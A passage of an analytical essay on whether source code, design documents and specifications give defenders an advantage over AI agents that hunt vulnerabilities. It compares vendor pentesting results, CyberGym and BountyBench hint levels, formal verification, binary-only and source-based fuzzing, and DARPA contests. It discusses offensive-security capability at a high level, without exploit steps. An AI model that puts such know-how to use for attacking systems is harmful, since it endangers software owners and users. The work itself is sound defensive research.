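Aikido's tests on its own platform produced the largest estimate, a sevenfold figure for high and critical flaws. Brown also reports in *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting* that white-box testing needed 15 agent launches per finding, compared with 31 for grey-box testing. Brown works in product marketing at Aikido and does not describe any attempt to match the systems in the two groups.

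The two figures are hard to reconcile. If both kinds of test had used the same number of launches, white-box testing would have produced about twice as many findings. To produce seven times as many severe ones, its share of severe findings would have to be more than three times as large. Alternatively, the white-box tests may have been larger or more numerous. In either case, firms that hand over their code might have bigger or previously untested applications.

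Aikido also paid for a comparison between its product and XBOW's. In March and April 2026, the security consultancy Doyensec ran both products, at $4,000 per test, on Fider and Photoview, two programs it picked at random from a list of 442. Escape later reused both programs. Doyensec checked every finding by hand. In *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, Carettoni and Trummer report 49 confirmed findings for Aikido and 31 for XBOW.

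In *Aikido vs XBOW*, published on Aikido's website, Frelas treats this as evidence that source access helps and describes XBOW as testing with no knowledge of the code. But Carettoni and Trummer describe uploading Fider's source code to XBOW as well. XBOW found more flaws than Aikido in Fider, 24 to 17. Aikido's overall lead came from Photoview, where it found 32 flaws and XBOW found 7.

Other differences between the products could explain that gap. XBOW could log in with only one account, and its support staff recommended using an administrator account. Aikido used both an administrator account and an ordinary user account. Having two accounts makes it much easier to notice that one user can see another's data.

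Frelas's account of XBOW conflicts with another of Aikido's claims. Brown lists server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf, among the flaws that only white-box testing finds, but XBOW found flaws of this kind in both programs. Either XBOW had the code, and the comparison doesn't test source access, or it found these flaws without the code, and Brown's claim is wrong.

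The choice of tool seems to matter more than access to the source, at least on Fider. With the source, Opus 4.8 alone found 7 flaws, Aikido 17, XBOW 24 and Cascade 28. Hacktron, another seller, reports 27 for $350. Without the source, Cascade found 26, more than Opus 4.8, Aikido or XBOW found with it. However, Escape and Hacktron judged their own findings, and Hacktron admits it overstated the severity of most of its own.

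The tools also reported different findings. Carettoni and Trummer matched only seven findings between Aikido and XBOW across the two programs, although they suspected that a closer look at root causes would reveal more matches. Echo's result with three AI models was similar.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Comparison | What it counts | Without source | With source | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
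| Zhang and colleagues, Android apps | Successful combinations, of 125 | 36 | 41 | 1.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Android apps | Distinct flaws | 12 | 17 | 1.4 |
| Escape, Cascade on Fider and Photoview | All confirmed flaws | 38 | 56 | 1.5 |
| Escape, Cascade on Duck Store, Fider and Photoview | High-severity flaws | 25 | 26 | 1.0 |
| Brown, Aikido's customers | Agent launches per finding | 31 | 15 | 2.1 |
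| Brown, Aikido's customers | High and critical flaws | Not given | Not given | 7 |

The comparisons disagree partly because they count different things. When researchers count successful attacks, an agent that breaks into an app through one flaw scores the same as an agent that could have used five, so source access makes little difference. It makes more difference when they count flaws. Attackers usually need only one way in, whereas defenders want to fix every flaw. In the matched tests, attackers succeeded only slightly less often without the source, while agents with it found 40% to 50% more flaws. This is moderately good news for defenders if they fix the flaws they find.

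How much source code helps also depends on the kind of flaw. A missing permission check can be obvious to anyone with two accounts, but other weaknesses may be almost impossible to find without reading a particular function. Escape's extra findings on Photoview were nearly all of medium or low severity, whereas Brown reports the biggest gains among severe flaws. Sellers' severity labels are not a sound basis for a ratio, because the two companies graded different systems by their own standards, and Doyensec's reviewers lowered the severity of 11 of Aikido's 32 Photoview findings.

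The ratio also depends on the target. With the same tool and reviewers, Escape's ratio was about 1.1 on Fider and 2.3 on Photoview. A comparison between two unmatched groups of customers could therefore produce very different ratios just because their targets differ.

Each seller's result also suits its business. Aikido encourages customers to share their code and reports the biggest benefit from it. XBOW tests live sites and finds that the live site matters more. Escape wants to reassure customers who can't share code and finds that they lose little. Companies choose which results to publish, though that doesn't make these figures false. The Android test comes from university researchers with no product to sell, which is a good reason to give it more weight despite its small size.

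### Why none of these ratios is λ

Anderson's λ is a ratio of search effort, but most of these tests measured other things, such as how often an agent succeeded within a budget or how many flaws it reported before stopping. The table below shows how misleading these measures can be as substitutes for λ, assuming that λ is 4 and that agents search at random for two hours each.

| Average time to find the flaw with source | Average time without source | Chance of success with source | Chance of success without source | Ratio of the chances |
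|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 24 minutes | 100% | 99% | 1.0 |
| 1 hour | 4 hours | 86% | 39% | 2.2 |
| 20 hours | 80 hours | 10% | 2% | 3.9 |

When flaws are easy to find, the agents with and without source code both succeed nearly every time, so the source appears not to help even though it makes the search four times faster. The ratio of their success rates comes close to λ when flaws are very hard to find, but both agents then fail nearly every time, and researchers would need a great many runs to measure the ratio. If Anderson's model is right, the flaws in well-tested software are mostly very hard to find.

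If every Android app had been equally hard to attack, success rates of 28.8% and 32.8% would imply a λ of about 1.2. But agents always succeeded against some apps and never against others, which pulls the estimate towards 1, so the true λ could be much higher. The success rates also don't show whether having the source code saved time. Half of all runs ended within 37 minutes, well short of the two-hour limit.

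Aikido's comparison of 31 launches against 15 is the closest in form to λ, since it compares effort per finding. But the launches targeted different systems, and an agent that reads a large codebase may use far more computing per launch than one that only sends requests to a website. Aikido's baseline was also grey-box testing, and an attacker without an account would probably have to work harder.

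None of these tests was set up to measure λ directly. That would require flaws in private code that no model has seen in training. Researchers would give the same agent each program with and without the source and record how much computing it used to find each flaw, as well as how much it used in runs where it never found the flaw.

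## What documents and specifications add to the code

Source code shows what a program does, and design documents record what its owner wants it to do. A specification describes the intended behaviour, such as a password-reset link expiring after an hour. An architecture document maps the parts of a system and its trust boundaries, the points where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. A permissions table lists who may do what. A threat model sets out what attackers might want, how they might get it and what defences are in place. It often includes weak points that the owner has knowingly accepted.

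The owner can give an AI agent the documents and specifications along with the code. Attackers normally lack these documents unless somebody leaks or steals them.

### A flaw the code doesn't show

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, that let any user delete another organisation's project. The faulty line deleted whichever project had a given ID. In an internal tool where all staff manage all projects, the same line would be correct. It was a flaw in Lunary because its customers are separate organisations that shouldn't be able to change each other's work. Someone who didn't know that could read the line many times and see nothing wrong.

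An agent can sometimes guess what the programmers intended. Just before the deletion, Lunary's code counted the projects belonging to the user's own organisation, which suggests the programmers thought of organisations as separate. Most online services also keep their customers' data separate. Guessing works less well for rules specific to one business, such as a clinic's rule that receptionists may see appointments but not test results. A wrong guess also produces a false alarm, and somebody then has to find out the actual rule.

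Other flaws don't depend on what the program's owner intended. A program that reads outside its own memory is always faulty, so an agent can recognise the problem without any documents. The largest experiment on giving agents extra information used only flaws of this kind.

### CyberGym's four levels

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 past memory-safety flaws from 188 open-source projects. For each flaw, an agent has to write a proof of concept that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. The researchers defined four levels of information and tested GPT-4.1 at each.

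| Level | What the agent receives | GPT-4.1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The unpatched source code | 3.5% |
| 1 | The code and a short description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also the crash trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed | Well above level 1 |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched code | Well above level 1 |

Level 0 scores understate how well agents find flaws. An agent that finds a flaw the patch didn't touch gets no credit, because its proof of concept crashes both versions. Such finds can still be valuable. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the code of 431 current projects, it found 22 zero-days. The description at level 1 therefore helps partly just by identifying which flaw counts.

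The description also gives a model most of what it needs to locate the flaw. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested small models, which fit on a single graphics card, on ten CyberGym tasks at level 1. In almost every run they examined, including the failures, the model named the right function and correctly explained the flaw. Runs failed because the model couldn't turn that explanation into an input that caused the crash. A defender could often start on a repair with the explanation alone.

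GPT-4.1's scores are out of date, as are the best results from 2025, which were 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 on the full set and 22.0% for GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now claim more than 90%. depthfirst sells security products and has its own internal tests, so it has some interest in calling the public benchmark obsolete. Epoch AI similarly judged that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated.

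Nearly all of these recent scores are for level 1. They show that a current model given a description of a flaw can usually reproduce it, but without matching level 0 scores we can't tell how much the description still helps. It might help less than it did in 2025, because better models need fewer hints, or it might help more, because they use hints better.

Scores can also reflect factors other than skill. On a test that Vals AI built from flaws newer than CyberGym's, GPT-6 Astra scored 41% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55%, while the far smaller Qwen 3.8 27B scored 68%. Refusals are a plausible explanation for the two lower scores, since OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict what their public models will do in cybersecurity.

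### How far to trust the scores

In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (November 2026), Ding and Wu questioned whether passing a CyberGym task means that the agent reproduced the intended flaw. They compared each task's description, patch and code versions with the original crash report and judged 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%) inconsistent.

The most common problem, found in 205 tasks, was that the supposedly fixed version still contained a flaw matching the description. An agent could follow the description and still fail because its input crashed both versions. In another 110 tasks, the description and patch were about a different flaw from the one in the crash report.

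Agents can also pass a task by accidentally triggering a flaw other than the intended one. In a full level 1 run, the model GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tasks. When Ding and Wu required evidence that it had triggered the intended flaw, the rate fell to 78.8%. Of the 99 passes this removed, 89 appeared to come from a different flaw that happened to disappear between the two versions, and the other 10 lacked enough evidence to judge.

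An AI model did most of this checking. To audit the tasks, it labelled each one twice, and human experts settled the 107 disagreements. A blind review of 90 tasks that had received the same label both times overturned two labels. Nobody has independently checked the verdicts on which flaw GLM-5.3 triggered. Errors of this size make a lead of a few points near the top of the table close to meaningless, but they are much too small to explain the rise from about 20% to over 80%.

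### Hints in other tests

BountyBench's 40 flaws cover a wider range than CyberGym's and include 14 cases of broken access control. Companies had paid rewards of up to $30,485 for reports of the flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave eight agents the source code and one of four levels of further information: none, the flaw's standard category, the category and the original report's title, or the whole report.

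The eight agents succeeded in 13 of 320 cases with no hint and in 150 with the whole report. The agent built on OpenAI's o3 and Codex, which did best without hints, rose from 12.5% to 47.5% with the report, while one built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 5.0% to 67.5%. The computing cost per success fell 35-fold, from about $90 to $2.56. This drop overstates the report's value, because agents given the report also received a script that checked whether their attack had worked. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would presumably succeed more often without hints.

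Telling the agents only the flaw's category nearly doubled the total value of the flaws they found, from $9,700 to $18,705. This hint doesn't require inside knowledge. There are fewer than 1,000 standard categories, so anyone with the code can run an agent once for each likely one, although most of those runs would be wasted. For Lunary, the next hint, the report's title, was more revealing. It mentioned a bug "to delete any org project", so the agent knew both where to look and what the owner didn't want.

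Two 2026 studies tested agents that had no source code. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5 attack 15 web applications and eight simulated company networks. For the web applications, GPT-5.5 received hints about which pages had flaws and then what type of flaw each page had. For the networks, it received a map and then the names of known flaws.

*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits web attacks into identifying a flaw and exploiting it. If an agent couldn't identify the flaw, the researchers gave it the flaw's public identifier and let it continue. Five agents each tried 50 flaws. They identified 48% to 58% unaided and exploited 48% to 66% once they knew which flaw to attack. Of 142 successful exploits, 51 came after the agent had failed to identify the flaw, so without help the total would have been about 91.

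| Test | Agents had source code? | Success with least information | Success with more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | Yes | 3.5% | 9.4% with a description |
| BountyBench, eight agents | Yes | 4% | 47% with the full report |
| AgentCyberRange websites, GPT-5.5 | No | 16.1% | 33.0% with hints |
| AgentCyberRange networks, GPT-5.5 | No | 31.7% | 46.3% with hints |
| Yu and colleagues, five agents | No | About 36% | 57% with the flaw's identifier |

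Yu and colleagues also report a success rate of 90%, but that agent had a library of templates for attacking known flaws. The same agent's success rate was 66% when it was given only the identifier. Even the identifier is an unusually helpful hint, since a model's training data may include published details of that flaw.

### Why these hints aren't design documents

All the large gains in the table came from information about a flaw that somebody had already found. For CyberGym's descriptions, for example, Wang and colleagues had an AI model rephrase the note that developers attached to the patch. Half of the descriptions are 24 words or shorter, and they typically give the flaw's approximate location and cause. A design document, by contrast, is written before anyone knows about the flaw, and it covers the whole system, so most of it is unrelated to any particular weakness.

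The network map in AgentCyberRange is the closest thing to an architecture document in any of these tests, but the rates in the table are for hints more concrete than the map. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also varied how much agents knew about simulated networks. The first increase in information made little difference, but naming the public flaws helped all four models substantially.

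That result makes sense if the usefulness of information depends roughly on how hard it is to discover. An agent inside a network can map it by probing, so a ready-made map does little more than save time. But the agent can't discover by probing that a clinic doesn't want receptionists to see test results. Documents may therefore help most with access-control flaws, which neither CyberGym nor the network tests were designed to measure.

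Direct tests are very rare. None of these studies gives an agent the same code with and without a real specification or threat model and compares the results. Such an experiment would need private software with realistic documents and a good number of flaws of intent, and it would have to count false alarms as well as flaws found. It should also include outdated documents, because many real documents are out of date.

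CyberGym's faulty tasks suggest that outdated documents might mislead AI agents. GLM-5.3 passed 64% of the tasks whose description and patch were about the wrong flaw, compared with 90% of those in which Ding and Wu found no inconsistency. Of its 70 passes on the mismatched tasks, 28 appeared to come from a flaw other than the one in the crash report. The mismatched tasks may also have been harder for other reasons. But an agent that trusts a wrong document will probably look in the wrong place, and a defender who relies on that agent may be falsely confident.

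### Tests as a partial specification

Developers' tests are also a kind of specification, since each one checks that the program still does something it should. They matter most when an agent repairs a flaw. In BountyBench, an agent built on GPT-4.1 wrote patches that stopped the attack in 34 of 40 cases, but 14 of those patches left the software failing its checks and would have looked successful without them.

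*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) used developers' tests in the same way on a larger scale, with 920 flaws from 139 projects. Its agents had to find, prove and fix flaws without being given a description. They often succeeded at patching but had difficulty finding and proving flaws. BountyBench shows the same pattern. Its best agents patched 90% of the flaws once they had the report.

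A company with private code usually has private tests, which help it fix flaws quickly without breaking anything. An attacker doesn't need to make such repairs. Better repair may be a more reliable benefit of inside information than any gain in finding flaws, though it depends on the tests covering the code that the patch changes.

### Proving that code meets a specification

Tests and AI reviews can miss flaws. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input the proof covers. Engineers state a property precisely, such as "this function never reads outside its memory", and a proof-checking program verifies each step of the proof. If the checker accepts the proof, people still need to trust the checker and the specification, but not the person or AI that wrote the proof.

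Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the rest of the system), took 20 person-years. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that it and its partner Theorem had used Claude to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first found and patched bugs that would have made the property false.

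Anthropic states that the proofs have limits. For example, the proof for a RISC-V chip library shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or products that use the library differently from the test programs.

The comparison with seL4 needs some care because the seL4 team proved that the kernel's code does what its specification says, which is a much stronger claim than freedom from memory errors. Anthropic, which sells Claude, also benefits from the comparison. Even so, 123 libraries is far more than anyone would have paid human experts to verify, and memory errors are among the most dangerous flaws in C and C++ software.

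### Can attackers match a proof?

In Anderson's model, defenders remove flaws one at a time and never know how many are left. A proof rules out every flaw of one kind within its scope, including any that would take a tester a billion hours to find. Running 40 agents instead of one, or using a better model, doesn't help an attacker break a property that really holds. A proof's advantage could therefore survive progress in AI even if a head start in searching does not.

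Attackers can use the same proof tools on open-source code. A failed proof may point to a flaw, so an attacker could look there first. But only the maintainers can fix the flaw in the official version, or rewrite awkward code until a proof succeeds. Defenders' lasting advantage comes more from controlling the code than from seeing it, so open-source projects have it too.

A proof that code meets its specification helps defenders only as long as it matches the software people are running. Every change to the code can invalidate the proof, so maintainers have to keep redoing it. Users who haven't installed the verified version get no benefit. A company can also verify its own code and still depend on an unverified component from another supplier.

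A bigger problem is that a proof shows only that code meets its specification, which may itself be incomplete or wrong. Lunary's code could have passed a proof of memory safety with the project-deletion flaw still in it. Catching that flaw would have required a specification saying that users may delete only their own organisation's projects. If the specification had said that any logged-in user may delete any project, the proof would have succeeded despite the flaw.

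Someone who knows what the owner wants has to write or check that rule. An AI model could draft a specification from the code, but if the code lacks a permission check, the draft may well lack it too. A separate design document could be very valuable here, because the model could compare the code with it.

Experts can leave gaps as well. In 2017, security researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens announced an attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Years earlier, other researchers had formally proved that the exchange in which a device and a network agree on a key was secure. The proof correctly showed that the key stayed secret, but it didn't require a device to install each key only once. The attack made devices install the same key again.

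## What source code gives a fuzzer

Most modern fuzzers work by trial and error with feedback. Someone supplies a few valid inputs, such as small image files for a program that displays images. The fuzzer makes random changes to one of them, runs the program on the result and records which parts of the code ran. If the changed file reached new code, the fuzzer keeps it to change again later. Otherwise it discards the file. After millions of runs, the kept files reach much deeper into the program than the original ones. The fuzzer also saves any file that crashes the program, and that file serves as a proof of concept for the crash.

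With the source code, a compiler can make a program record its coverage, which is the share of its code that the tests have run. The compiler can also add checks for errors that wouldn't cause a crash. Testers can read the source to learn how to write small test programs that call functions deep inside a library.

Fuzzing researchers use "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" to describe how closely the fuzzer analyses the program, not what the tester is allowed to read. A black-box fuzzer ignores the program's internals, and a grey-box fuzzer records code coverage. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) explains that a white-box fuzzer works out mathematically which inputs would send the program down each path. Someone who has only the binary can still run a grey-box fuzzer, so "source-based" and "binary-only" are clearer terms for comparing fuzzing with and without source code.

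### Recording coverage without the source

A binary-only fuzzer can run the program in an emulator, which imitates a processor and can observe every step, but this is slow. It can instead insert the recording code directly into the binary. This is difficult because inserting instructions moves the existing ones, so addresses stored in the program may point to the wrong place.

Two research tools from 2020 and 2021 largely closed the speed gap between binary-only and source-based fuzzing. *RetroWrite* (Dinesh, Burow and colleagues, 2020) matched the speed of source-based fuzzing to within measurement noise, though only for certain C programs. In *Breaking Through Binaries* (Nagy, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2021), recording coverage in eight real programs added 24% to the running time when a compiler inserted the recording code, 27% to 32% with the paper's rewriter, ZAFL, and 256% with an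 emulator. *Same Coverage, Less Bloat* (2021) reports a binary-only method that was faster than a source-based tool, although the owner of the source could presumably use the same method.

The newest comparison, *PeAR* (Charles, Oslington and colleagues, 2026), measured how much code source-based and binary-only fuzzers reached in 20 programs from FuzzBench, a standard benchmark, with ten 24-hour runs each. In its best configuration, the team's own tool averaged 90% of the source-based fuzzer's coverage. It reached at least 92% on 17 of the programs, averaging 98% across those 17. On the other three, it reached 73% (freetype2), 53% (lcms) and 1% (libpcap).

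Every binary-only tool that ran on libpcap, including the emulator, reached only 1%, so the cause probably isn't a flaw in one rewriter. The program may check for a particular value early on. Guessing four bytes at once takes a fuzzer about four billion tries. If a compiler splits the check into four single-byte checks, the fuzzer gets feedback after each correct byte and needs only about a thousand. Nagy and colleagues made the same kind of change to binaries, so large gaps like this one needn't be permanent.

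The 90% average leaves out three programs that PeAR couldn't rewrite properly, and two others needed manual help. *Fuzzing binary-only targets*, part of the documentation for the widely used fuzzer AFL++, warns that rewriters "don't always work" and says AFL++'s fastest emulation modes are 2 to 5 times slower than source-based fuzzing. Operating-system kernels are even harder to fuzz without source code. According to *A Survey of Operating System Kernel Fuzzing* (2025), 95% of the techniques for doing so give only coarse coverage information.

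Charles and colleagues didn't count flaws, but the two older studies did, using small programs with planted flaws. Dinesh and colleagues found a similar number of flaws with and without the source, and Nagy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. Planted flaws are artificial, and with only five runs of each test, the researchers could have missed a modest difference. Nagy and colleagues also fuzzed five commercial programs that they had only as binaries. ZAFL took 1 to 13 hours on average to find each of the five memory flaws they describe. An attacker with a copy of a shipped product could search it for flaws in the same way.

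### Errors that don't cause a crash

A program that reads one byte past the end of a block of memory usually keeps running, so the fuzzer detects no crash and misses the error. To catch such errors, developers have the compiler add a sanitizer, a set of checks that stops the program at the faulty access. The compiler has information about where each variable begins and ends, but much of it is missing from the binary. Chen, Shi and colleagues say the lack of good sanitizers has held back binary-only fuzzing.

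Dinesh and colleagues tested sanitizers on 5,914 small programs, each with a memory flaw.

| Sanitizer | Needs source code? | Flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | Yes | 4,489 (76%) |
| Dinesh and colleagues' binary version of it | No | 3,257 (55%) |
| Valgrind Memcheck | No | 1,785 (30%) |

Source code was therefore more useful for detecting flaws than for reaching code, at least in 2020. Some of the difference was due to unfinished engineering. For example, the binary version didn't fully check one type of repeated instruction.

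Binary-only sanitizers have improved since then. *MallocSan* (Belkhiri, Dagenais and Lamothe, 2026) reports that its tool caught every flaw it was designed to catch in tests from the same collection, with no false alarms. It made programs run 4.8 times slower on average, compared with 18.6 times for Memcheck. But it covers only the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs, and many dangerous flaws are elsewhere. The slowdown also reduces the number of tests a fuzzer can run.

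### Each new flaw costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied nearly 300 open-source programs and found that each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of new flaws, or fewer. A fuzzer that runs a few times slower therefore misses only about as many flaws as one or two doublings would add. The computing power needed to find each further flaw also grows exponentially. In their example, a company fuzzes on 25,000 machines until it stops finding flaws, then switches to 2.5 million machines and finds five more in a month. To find another five in a month, an attacker would need 250 million machines.

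Finding the same flaws sooner takes far fewer extra machines than finding more flaws, because doubling the number of machines halves the time needed. A defender whose fuzzer runs four times faster can find any given flaw in a quarter of the time. Over the same month, though, that speedup adds only as many flaws as doubling the number of machines twice would.

This happens because some flaws are easy to trigger and others are triggered extremely rarely. Fuzzing soon finds the easy ones. The next flaw might take twice as many tests to trigger, and the one after that twice as many again. Anderson's K/t failure rate implies the same pattern, because each doubling of the testing time covers a period twice as long as the last, in which flaws turn up half as often.

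We can use this to estimate what source access is worth to a defender. Suppose each doubling of fuzzing finds one new flaw, and an attacker does A times as much fuzzing as the defender. Together they do 1 + A times the defender's fuzzing, so the attacker should find about log₂(1 + A) flaws that the defender missed. If the attacker has no source code and so fuzzes λ times slower, the number falls to log₂(1 + A/λ). The table uses a λ of 4, which is within AFL++'s range for emulation.

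| Attacker's computing, relative to the defender's | Flaws the defender missed, attacker with source | Same, attacker without source |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| The same | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 6.7 | 4.7 |

Without the source, a small attacker misses most of the flaws it would otherwise find, but the best-funded attacker misses only about two out of seven. A constant-factor advantage therefore protects well against attackers with modest budgets but poorly against a government.

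The evidence that finding linearly more vulnerabilities takes exponentially more machines has limits. Böhme and Falk rescaled the timings of ordinary runs instead of running thousands of machines. Their method assumes that machines share their progress instantly, which makes extra machines look more useful than they would be. Their count of vulnerabilities comes from only 25 programs with known flaws, although coverage and crashes showed a similar pattern across many more programs. The rule also fails if all the flaws are equally rare, as in Anderson's example of a million obscure flaws, because an attacker with twice the machines then finds nearly twice as many.

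Another option is to choose each test more carefully, as white-box fuzzers do. Böhme and Falk report that Böhme and Paul (2016) showed that even the most effective method loses to fast random testing if it takes too long to produce each test. Suppose a random fuzzer runs 1,000 tests a second, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a flaw. It needs about 17 minutes on average to find the flaw. A systematic tool whose tests are each 1,000 times likelier to succeed must run one test a second to break even. But if the random fuzzer's chance is one in a trillion, it needs about 32 years, and a systematic tool can take far longer over each test and still find the flaw sooner.

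An AI agent can also test software by reading its source code slowly and carefully, and AI reviews have found flaws that years of fuzzing missed. It makes sense to fuzz first and then use the agent to look for the remaining flaws. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) argue that most projects couldn't afford to scan large codebases continuously with the best models, whereas fuzzing is cheap and produces almost no false positives. They work for Google, which runs a free fuzzing service and sells AI models.

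### Test programs written by AI

More computing power doesn't help if the tests never reach the flawed code. A library is a collection of functions for other programs to use, so it doesn't run by itself. To fuzz it, someone has to write a harness, a small test program that passes the fuzzer's data to one of the functions. FuzzBench supplies ready-made harnesses, so Charles and colleagues' comparison leaves out the work of writing them, which may be where source code helps most.

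Google's free OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source projects, and in 2023 Google began using language models to write harnesses for it. Google's *Leveling up fuzzing* (2024) reports that the AI-written harnesses reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 C and C++ projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. Fuzzing with these harnesses uncovered 26 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic. The OpenSSL flaw had probably existed for two decades, and Google believes the existing human-written harnesses couldn't have found it.

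The 26 vulnerabilities are few compared with the more than 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had helped fix in eight years, but they were in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. Because the computing required grows exponentially with the number of new flaws found, finding even a few more with the old harnesses would have taken a great deal of it. A new harness can avoid this by making it easy to trigger a flaw that was previously almost impossible to trigger.

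Google improved its results partly by giving the model type definitions, existing tests and information about where the code uses each function. Most of this comes from the source code, which newer systems also depend on. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that starts from a project's source code and runs the whole fuzzing process. The agents in *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) consult the source and documentation as they work.

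Even with source code, many harnesses fail. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), the best system reached the intended function and kept increasing its coverage in 75% of cases, but never reached the function in 12.5%. Some crashes came from mistakes in the harness, such as calling a function in a way that no real program would. A developer who knows the code can rule out these crashes more easily than an outsider.

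In *LibLMFuzz*, Hardgrove and Hastings (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write fuzzing harnesses for four compiled libraries without their source code. It eventually produced a harness that compiled for each of 558 functions, and about three quarters of its 1,601 attempts passed a short trial run.

However, many of the harnesses were nearly useless. One function in the library cJSON expects the memory address of a data structure. From the binary, the model could tell only that the function takes a 64-bit number, so its harness passed random numbers. Nearly all such numbers are invalid addresses, so the harness barely tested the function. By contrast, one of the harnesses Google generated with AI from source code found a new vulnerability in another part of cJSON, which a human-written harness already covered.

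The two projects used different models and methods, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference is due to source code. Hardgrove and Hastings didn't measure coverage within functions or count flaws, and their model had partly memorized these popular libraries in training. The model was also fairly weak by current standards, and a newer one could probably recover more of the missing types from the binary. For now, harness writing looks like the part of fuzzing where source code helps most, but nobody has measured the advantage properly.

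### What a fuzzer can't recognise

Fuzzing mainly finds memory errors and crashes. SC Media reports that most of OSS-Fuzz's 26 AI-assisted finds were out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory it shouldn't. If a fuzzer sent Lunary a request to delete another organisation's project, the project would disappear without a crash, and the fuzzer would record a normal response.

A tester can add a check for such cases, as Zhang and colleagues did with probes for Android apps, but they have to know what the owner forbids. So we can't infer from the fairly small gap between source-based and binary-only fuzzing how well attackers can find authorisation flaws without the source.

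An attacker who has no binary for a private hosted service, such as an online bank, can't record coverage while fuzzing it. The AFL++ documentation describes fuzzing a binary without coverage feedback as "not effective". The bank's own team therefore has a much larger fuzzing advantage over attackers than the vendor of a shipped program does, but fuzzers don't recognise many of the flaws that matter most to a bank.

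## Automated hacking contests

DARPA, a research agency of the US military, has run two large contests for cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, the systems attacked one another, and none of them had source code. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, every system had the source code and only needed to find and fix vulnerabilities. The two contests allow a rough comparison of how such systems perform with and without source code, although a lot else changed between them.

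### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Seven systems competed in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. According to DARPA's *CGC*, the organisers commissioned the software for the contest, so nobody had analysed it before. Each system received the same programs as binaries, defended its own copies and attacked those of its rivals. It could also study the patched versions its rivals deployed, so attackers and defenders had practically the same information. A mailing-list thread, *DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017), gives the number of program sets as 82. The contest ran for 96 rounds in just over nine hours, according to the data archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

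In each round, a system's score for each program set was

availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a program stopped working properly or used too many resources. Security was 2 if no rival had broken the program and lower if one had. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the number of rivals the system could successfully attack. A perfect system therefore earned 400 points per program set per round.

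fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, applied this formula to DARPA's raw data and worked out what a system that did nothing at all would have scored.

| System | Total score |
|---|---|
| Theoretical maximum | 568,800 |
| Mayhem (first) | 270,042 |
| Xandra (second) | 262,036 |
| A system that did nothing | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish (third) | 254,452 |
| Crspy (last) | 236,248 |

The idle system would have come third. Its score implies that about 82% of the time, no system had a working attack on a given program set in a given round. Leaving a program unpatched was therefore usually safe, while a patch could slow it down or break it. fuzyll thought that most teams lost points on availability. Mayhem won even though a technical fault stopped it from doing anything for about the last 30 rounds. In 24 of the last 25 rounds, it scored exactly what the idle system would have.

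The idle system's score may be somewhat too high. Some late attacks may have failed only because every rival had already patched the flaw, and those attacks would have worked on a system that never patched. fuzyll also relied on DARPA's round-by-round scoring without checking it.

Mechanical Phish did not win, even though Shellphish, the team that built it, reports that it carried out more successful exploits than any other system. Patching may have been especially hard without source code, because changing a binary, whether to patch it or to insert a fuzzer's recording code, can break other parts of it.

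The Register (2016) reported that the teams found and patched 420 flaws. There were only 82 program sets, so that figure probably counts submissions, including several teams' patches for the same flaw. The cost of each fix is also hard to estimate, because the $55 million budget given in Communications of the ACM is for the whole programme. DARPA gave each team a machine with more than a thousand processor cores, so the final itself was not cheap to run.

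### The AI Cyber Challenge

For the second contest, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects written in C and Java, such as curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They modelled most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them by hand, so that language models wouldn't have seen them in training. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account, in *SoK*. They include members of the winning team and of a company that helped run the contest.

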